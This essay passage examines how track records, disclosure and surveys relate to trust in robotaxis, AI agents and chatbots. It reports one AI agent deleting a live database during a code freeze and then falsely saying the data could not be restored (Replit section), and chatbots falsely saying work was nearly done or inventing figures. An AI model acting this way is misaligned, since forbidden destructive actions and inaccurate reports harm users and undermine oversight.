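An outsider who sees the first two buyers adopt an agent can put the chance that it is good at about 84%, and seeing 1,000 adoptions doesn't change that estimate. A bad agent has a 9% chance of getting favourable results in its first two trials. If the first two trials disagree, they cancel out and the next two buyers start afresh, so about 16% of bad agents are eventually adopted by every later buyer. If just ten buyers had published their trial results, with seven favourable and three unfavourable, the chance that the agent is good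 would be about 97%.

A cascade is also easy to break. One unfavourable published test can be enough, even if it is no more accurate than a single buyer's trial. A buyer whose own trial also goes badly then sees even odds that the agent is reliable and declines, so later decisions again reflect what buyers found in their own trials. A small independent study can therefore deserve more attention than a long list of customers.

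Real buyers can learn more than buyers in the model, because some failures become public and some firms drop the agent. But vendors announce new customers more readily than lost ones. Firms also adopt agents for reasons unrelated to reliability, such as a low price or bundling with software they already use.

### The Epic sepsis model

A widely used medical prediction model shows that adoption can be weak evidence of reliability. Epic, a US medical records software company, offered hospitals a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model only scored patients and left decisions to clinicians, so it wasn't an agent. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021, when Wong and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

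They tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of those, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 12% involved sepsis.

The researchers also measured how often a randomly chosen patient with sepsis would score higher than one without it. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic reported between 76% and 83% in its documents, but Wong and colleagues found 63%.

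Epic objected that the study didn't account for the tuning that hospitals should do before they use the model. The study also covered only one health system, and Epic has since revised the model. Still, the weakness had not become widely known even after hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, because a hospital can install a model without measuring how well it works or publishing the results. Many hospitals already bought their records software from Epic, which could explain the adoptions without hospitals copying one another.

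### What a useful published record would contain

A record that showed results by type of case could help the second retailer much more. Suppose the vendor published these figures for one version of the refund agent, counting every wrong proposal, including those that clerks corrected.

| Type of case | Cases | Wrong proposals | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple returns | 8,000 | 40 | 0.5% |
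| Disputed orders | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| All cases | 10,000 | 240 | 2.4% |

If only 5% of the second retailer's orders are disputed, it can expect an error rate of about 1% rather than 2.4%. To trust that estimate, it would also need to know what counted as an error, how severe the errors were, how anyone checked for errors the clerks missed, and which model, instructions and tools the agent used on which dates.

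Pan and colleagues call for a shared collection of field records that links each failure to its exposure, software version and operating conditions. They report that none exists for agents, partly because companies do not share detailed field data.

One reason is privacy, since refund logs contain names, addresses and complaints. Even a count can identify someone if only one customer returned a wheelchair that month. Publishing totals and merging very small groups would remove most of this risk. An auditor bound to confidentiality could check the totals against the original log.

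Companies also worry that a detailed record could show competitors how much business they do, and a description of each failure could teach fraudsters which tricks work. A vendor that publishes its failures may look worse than a rival that keeps quiet. Kumar and colleagues observe that vendors with well-developed disclosure programmes become more visible in their registry, so disclosure can lengthen a company's list of incidents. This is a good argument for making rivals publish in the same format. Trout and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous system for other reports, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation.

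Finally, published records can lead to false comparisons when agents handle different mixes of cases. Suppose a rival's agent gets 1% of simple returns and 12% of disputed orders wrong, so it is worse at both. If only 5% of its cases are disputed, its overall error rate is about 1.6%, which looks better than the other agent's 2.4%. Separate error rates for each type of case would correct this, as long as both vendors sort cases in the same way. A vendor could lower its error rate for one type by changing which cases it counts there, so the sorting rules need an outside check as much as the error counts do.

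## Has a longer record brought more trust and more use?

Waymo already publishes much of the kind of information the second retailer would want about its refund agent: how far its cars have driven, how often they crash, and how human drivers would have done in the same places. Robotaxis are therefore a useful test of whether a long and good public record is enough to earn trust. By contrast, most software agents have short or private records, yet people and firms have adopted them quickly.

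### Robotaxi rides and public opinion

Waymo's cars completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, a state record and 50% more than a year earlier. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, adds that rides in the third quarter were 3% below the second, a dip that coincided with a long pause in freeway trips. Reported collisions fell from 291 to 201 between the two quarters, although the cars drove 18% farther.

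Public confidence in self-driving vehicles has hardly changed. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) puts its confidence index at 39 out of 100, the same as in 2024 and two points higher than in 2023. Fewer than one in four respondents said they were comfortable riding in a fully self-driving vehicle. The index covers trucks, public transport and plans to buy a self-driving car as well as robotaxis, and all 2,898 respondents owned vehicles. But Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* reports similar attitudes among 5,119 US adults in February 2026. In that survey, 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable in a driverless car, and 7% said very or extremely comfortable.

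Surveys give different figures for how many people have tried a robotaxi. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* cites 18%, from the car-industry firm Cox Automotive. Pew's 5% is more believable. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, found 7% in a larger national survey at about the same time. In Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5% of residents had used a robotaxi in the past year, according to the University of Southern California's LABarometer survey (2026).

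A few heavy users can produce a lot of rides, so the number of Waymo rides can double while most people have seen the cars but never ridden in one. *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites an estimate by the data firm YipitData that Waymo had 15% of the value of ride-hailing bookings in Los Angeles and San Francisco in June 2026.

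In October 2026 YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reported that Americans' impression of Waymo had declined during the year while their willingness to consider using it grew. Both could happen without anybody changing their mind. Suppose that of 100 people, 14 like Waymo, 6 dislike it and 80 have no opinion, which gives a net impression of +8. A year later, 30 of the undecided have formed a view, 13 for and 17 against, so the net impression is 27 − 23 = +4. If a third of those who like Waymo would consider a ride, the number who would consider one has grown from about 5 to 9.

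### Why riders and the public disagree

People who have ridden in driverless cars are far more positive about them than people who haven't. EVMagz reports that in JD Power's 2024 robotaxi study, 76% of riders had confidence in the cars, compared with 20% of people who had never ridden in one. Pew found that 40% of riders would be very or extremely comfortable in a driverless car, compared with 5% of non-riders.

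Some of this gap must come from who chooses to ride. Batur and Pendyala found that 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 3.1% of those with some college education, and that better-educated people were also more comfortable with self-driving cars in general. Ride-hailing habits matter too. YipitData compared 268 unusually heavy early Waymo users with Uber customers in the same cities who had never used Waymo. In the first half of 2025, the Waymo users averaged 22.8 ride-hailing trips and the Uber customers averaged 12.9.

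Self-selection doesn't explain everything. In the Cox survey, 83% of riders said that riding had improved their view of self-driving cars, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). But this figure relies on riders' memories of their earlier views, and people who hated the idea presumably never rode. To measure the effect of a ride properly, researchers would have to offer free trips to a random half of a group of non-riders and survey both halves.

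Even if riding caused the whole gap, it would change national opinion slowly. With Pew's percentages, increasing the share of riders from 5% to 20% of adults would raise the share who are very or extremely comfortable from about 7% to 12%.

Riding also gives people little evidence about safety. Hubbard gives an average trip of 4.25 miles, so someone who has taken 50 rides has travelled about 210 miles. Over that distance, the chance of an injury crash is about 0.08% at the human rate in Waymo's benchmark and about 0.014% at Waymo's rate. At either rate, almost every rider would complete 50 trips without an injury crash. Riders learn whether the car brakes smoothly and stops at the right door, and many apparently conclude that it is safe. Waymo's crash record supports that conclusion, but riders probably didn't base it on that record.

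Most non-riders don't seem persuaded by the record either. In the Cox survey, 64% of them wanted a self-driving car to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. Waymo's cars already have 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, so these people may not know the figures, may not believe them, or may be thinking of deaths, for which there is still too little evidence. In Los Angeles County, only 9% of residents rated driverless cars as safe from accidents. This was the lowest score for any form of transport, though not significantly different statistically from Uber and Lyft (12%). Waymo's own data show 65% fewer injury crashes in Los Angeles.

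Scripps News reports that Cox's Vanessa Ton blames slow progress on safety concerns and high-profile incidents. A growing fleet gives journalists more to report. If the cars drive twice as far and their crash rate falls by 30%, the number of crashes still rises by 40%. Journalists can't report the crashes that would have happened with human drivers. But surveys provide only weak evidence that single incidents have a lasting effect. JD Power's index was slightly higher in 2024 than in 2023, the year of the most notorious robotaxi scandal in the US, though an annual index would miss a fall that lasted only a few months.

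People also have reasons to avoid robotaxis that a better crash record would not address. In JD Power's 2026 survey, 30% said self-driving vehicles would not be valuable to them at any stage of life. HeadTopics' *Poll* describes a Toronto survey in which 12% worried most about taxi and Uber drivers losing work, and it mentions a cycling advocate who expected more traffic. Many people in that survey still worried about safety, with 45% expecting more danger to pedestrians and cyclists and 19% expecting less. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that most Londoners are uncomfortable with the cars but tend to believe they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

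The Toronto poll also asked people to choose between two $20 rides that would arrive at the same time. Of those asked, 15% chose Waymo and 71% chose a car with a driver. Taking $5 off the Waymo ride nearly doubled its share, to 27%, though people had learned nothing new about its safety.

Passengers may also want a driverless car for reasons unrelated to how well it drives. In Los Angeles County, 21% of women considered driverless rides safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for rides with a driver. Men rated the two about equally. A woman might therefore prefer a robotaxi even if she thinks it is no better than an Uber driver at avoiding crashes.

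### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its permission to run driverless cars in California three weeks after one crash. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the safety of the cars and misrepresentation of safety information. According to the DMV, the video Cruise first showed its officials ended before the dragging, and they learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full recording in several meetings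 but that internet problems had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Employees who knew about the dragging had not mentioned it and had relied on the video to show it. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report in a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

The crash was weak statistical evidence against Cruise. Its cars had travelled roughly 5 million miles without a driver, and at the human rate in Waymo's benchmark, people would have had about one serious crash over that distance. The dragging was stronger evidence because it exposed a specific fault. The software didn't detect that a person was under the car, and it made the situation worse. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change that software. A regulator could reasonably have suspended the permits for that fault alone until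 Cruise fixed it.

The failure to disclose the dragging also cast doubt on the rest of the company's record. Regulators rely on companies to describe each crash and usually assume the reports are complete. If they suspect that a company reports only half of its serious failures, they have to double their estimate of its failure rate, including for years in which nothing seemed to go wrong. A software fix doesn't remove that suspicion. Waymo, which ran similar cars on the same streets, kept its permits.

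### What firms say about software agents

Surveys of firms can make trust in agents look almost absent or almost universal, depending on the question. Fortune (2025) reported that only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own, based on a July 2025 survey of 603 leaders. Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026) found that 98% of 200 leaders could name conditions under which they would let an agent change live systems. The same person could easily give both answers, since allowing an agent to act under certain conditions doesn't require fully trusting it. Companies that sell automation or cloud services paid for both surveys.

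VentureBeat, a technology news site, has asked much the same question in repeated surveys, which makes its results more useful. It asks whether firms let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, with no human review, or are working towards that within a year. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that the combined share fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The table adds figures for June from *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* (2026) and for July from Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026).

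| | June 2026 | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Allow or plan some changes without human review | 66% | 75% | 56% |
| Had an agent or AI feature pass tests, then fail a customer | 50% | 49% | 61% |

The 75% and 56% figures cover only firms that deploy autonomous agents, whereas June's 66% appears to cover all respondents. Among all respondents, August's figure is 47%. August's 61% covers only firms that test agents before release, so the apparent rise in failures may not be real.

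The 56% also includes firms that have not yet dropped human approval for any changes. In August, 32% of firms with agents already allowed some unreviewed changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were working towards it. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August.

With samples this small, the 19-point fall would have a margin of error of at least 12 points even if VentureBeat had chosen firms at random. Instead, respondents volunteer, and each survey reaches a different group. Plumb notes that final decision-makers made up 53% of the August sample and 44% of the July one. That difference cannot explain the fall, because decision-makers were more permissive. If each group had answered as it did in July, the August mix would have produced about 77%. A bigger concern is that the share of firms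 using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which is hard to believe of a stable group of firms. Some of the fall in willingness to drop human review may therefore come from comparing different kinds of company.

Firms don't seem to take autonomy away from agents after bad experiences. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that, in the July survey, firms whose agents had failed customers trusted automated tests less than other firms did, but were moving faster towards letting agents work without review. This doesn't show that failure makes firms bolder, because firms that use agents more have more chances to see one fail. If each agent has a 10% chance of a visible failure in a year, a firm with ten agents has a 65% chance of seeing at least one. Firm size may also play a part. In June, firms with at least 2,500 employees were more likely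 than smaller ones both to allow or plan unreviewed changes (70% against 64%) and to report failures (54% against 48%).

Managers may give agents considerable freedom while doubting that they can control them. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies. More than half said their teams' AI systems could act without routine review or finish whole processes without approval. In the same survey, 87% said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, and 45% believed staff used AI output without checking it.

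Firms also give up on agents for reasons that have little to do with reliability. In ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* (2026), the Gartner analyst Anushree Verma attributes failed pilots to unclear business value, rising cost and weak risk controls. An agent with an excellent record could still have unclear business value or rising costs.

### Public trust in AI

Among the US public, trust in AI companies has recently fallen while use has grown. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) uses survey data from the polling firm Morning Consult. The share of Americans who said they used AI chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Average net trust in ten AI brands, meaning the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it, fell from 12.1 points in October 2025 to 8.5 in April 2026. On a separate question about AI in general, the share who did not trust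 it at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026.

The pattern depends on the starting date. Net trust in the brands was only 6.2 in January 2025, so trust and use both rose between then and April 2026. The survey question is about whether people trust a company "to do the right thing", which is closer to what Lee and See call purpose than to how often its product works. Laughlin points out that the decline came amid news of layoffs, privacy incidents and deepfakes. The decline was steeper among Democrats, while trust among Republicans held fairly steady. That split would be odd if people were responding mainly to error rates.

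In other countries, trust and use have often grown together. In Japan, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each gained 15.5 percentage points in their share of users in a year, and trust in both rose. Net trust in ChatGPT fell in the US, Canada and Australia but rose in most of the other countries with published trends. It ranged from 3 points in Canada to 80 in Nigeria. People in both countries commonly use ChatGPT in English, so any difference in how well it works across languages is unlikely to explain the gap. The 77-point difference must come largely from something other than the product's record.

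### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an AI agent on the coding platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything, but the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

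Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced changes, including automatic separation of the development and live databases and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

Triscritti and Kurtzig, in *The companies cutting humans for AI*, present the deletion as a predictable result of leaving people out of the process. Any loss of customers isn't visible in Replit's revenue, which had passed $100 million annualised in June 2025, the month before the incident, and was reported at $150 million in September. Lemkin himself went on to build more software with Replit.

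Revenue is a crude measure of how users reacted. New customers who had never heard of the incident could have replaced old ones who left, and Replit might have grown faster had the incident not happened. Other customers could have kept paying but stopped giving the agent access to live databases, a large change in behaviour that revenue would not show. Replit has not published the data that would settle the question, namely how many existing customers left in the following weeks and whether those who stayed gave the agent less access to live data.

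### Does trust drive use?

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* that chatbot use doesn't fit a common assumption in industry, government and research, which is that users adopt a system because they trust it and trust it because it works reliably. Between April and July 2025 they studied 51 people in the US, Germany and Singapore who used a chatbot every day. Participants recorded examples of their use on video, and the researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work.

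A business owner the researchers call Rhonda asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the slides herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her with much bigger things, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student, Sal, acted out his anger at a chatbot that had invented a figure in some investment advice, then laughed it off. He said the chatbot could not break his trust because he had never trusted it.

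Beacock and colleagues conclude that the people they studied weigh errors against what they gain, above all a sense that they can do more with their lives. The researchers question the older ideas that people need a basic level of reliability before they will use a machine and that trust builds gradually with each success. Many participants were very enthusiastic at the start, and later failures did little to reduce their enthusiasm.

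The choice makes sense even for someone with a low opinion of the system. If it gets a share r of tasks right, each success gains the user G and each failure costs L, using it pays on average when

r × G > (1 − r) × L

Suppose a chatbot produces a usable presentation 70% of the time. If each success saves the user two hours and each failure wastes three, the user gains an average of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 hours per attempt. If each failure wasted ten hours, the user would lose an average of 1.6 hours per attempt and would be better off not using the chatbot for this task.

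People who believe that trust drives use can reasonably object that the study recruited only daily users, so it excluded anyone who had given up on chatbots after a bad failure. The rule above also contains r, the user's estimate of how often the system is right, which is very close to what most researchers mean by trust. When one participant, a salesman called Teddy, said a small chance of error was worth it if the damage would be small, he was relying on a judgement of reliability, even if he didn't call it trust.

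Lee and See had separated trust from reliance two decades earlier, and never claimed that one always leads to the other. Trust may affect how people use a system more than whether they use it. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who rated the assistant more highly delegated more cases to it. In the house-hunting study, where an adviser was useful only if it was right, many people stopped opening its suggestions after repeated bad ones. A chatbot that makes up a figure may still be useful because it cheered its user up or gave them an idea.

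This defence fails if "trust" means any expectation that using a system will be worthwhile, because all use would then count as trust and the concept could not predict who will use a system. Beacock and colleagues are right that a measure of perceived reliability alone would have predicted Rhonda's behaviour badly. Their own explanation is also incomplete, since one participant, Isaac, often used AI to look things up but felt no gain in agency. An experiment could compare the two accounts by varying a system's error rate and its usefulness separately, then measuring who keeps using it. Interviews cannot make that comparison or show whether the gains people reported were real. In METR's first trial, developers felt they were working faster when they were working more slowly.

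The participants mostly used chatbots, whose answers they could read before acting on them. Users have less chance to check an agent's work before it sends an email or deletes a database, and a robotaxi passenger has almost none. Batur and Pendyala found that 74% of Americans want to be able to take control of a self-driving car if something goes wrong, which a Waymo passenger cannot do. The possible loss is also much larger. Rhonda could benefit from her chatbot even if she thought it failed one time in three, but a far smaller perceived risk can put someone off a robotaxi. Suppose someone thinks a robotaxi ride carries an extra one-in-a-million risk of death compared with a human driver, and values avoiding death at $10 million. The expected loss is $10, so a $5 discount would not persuade them.
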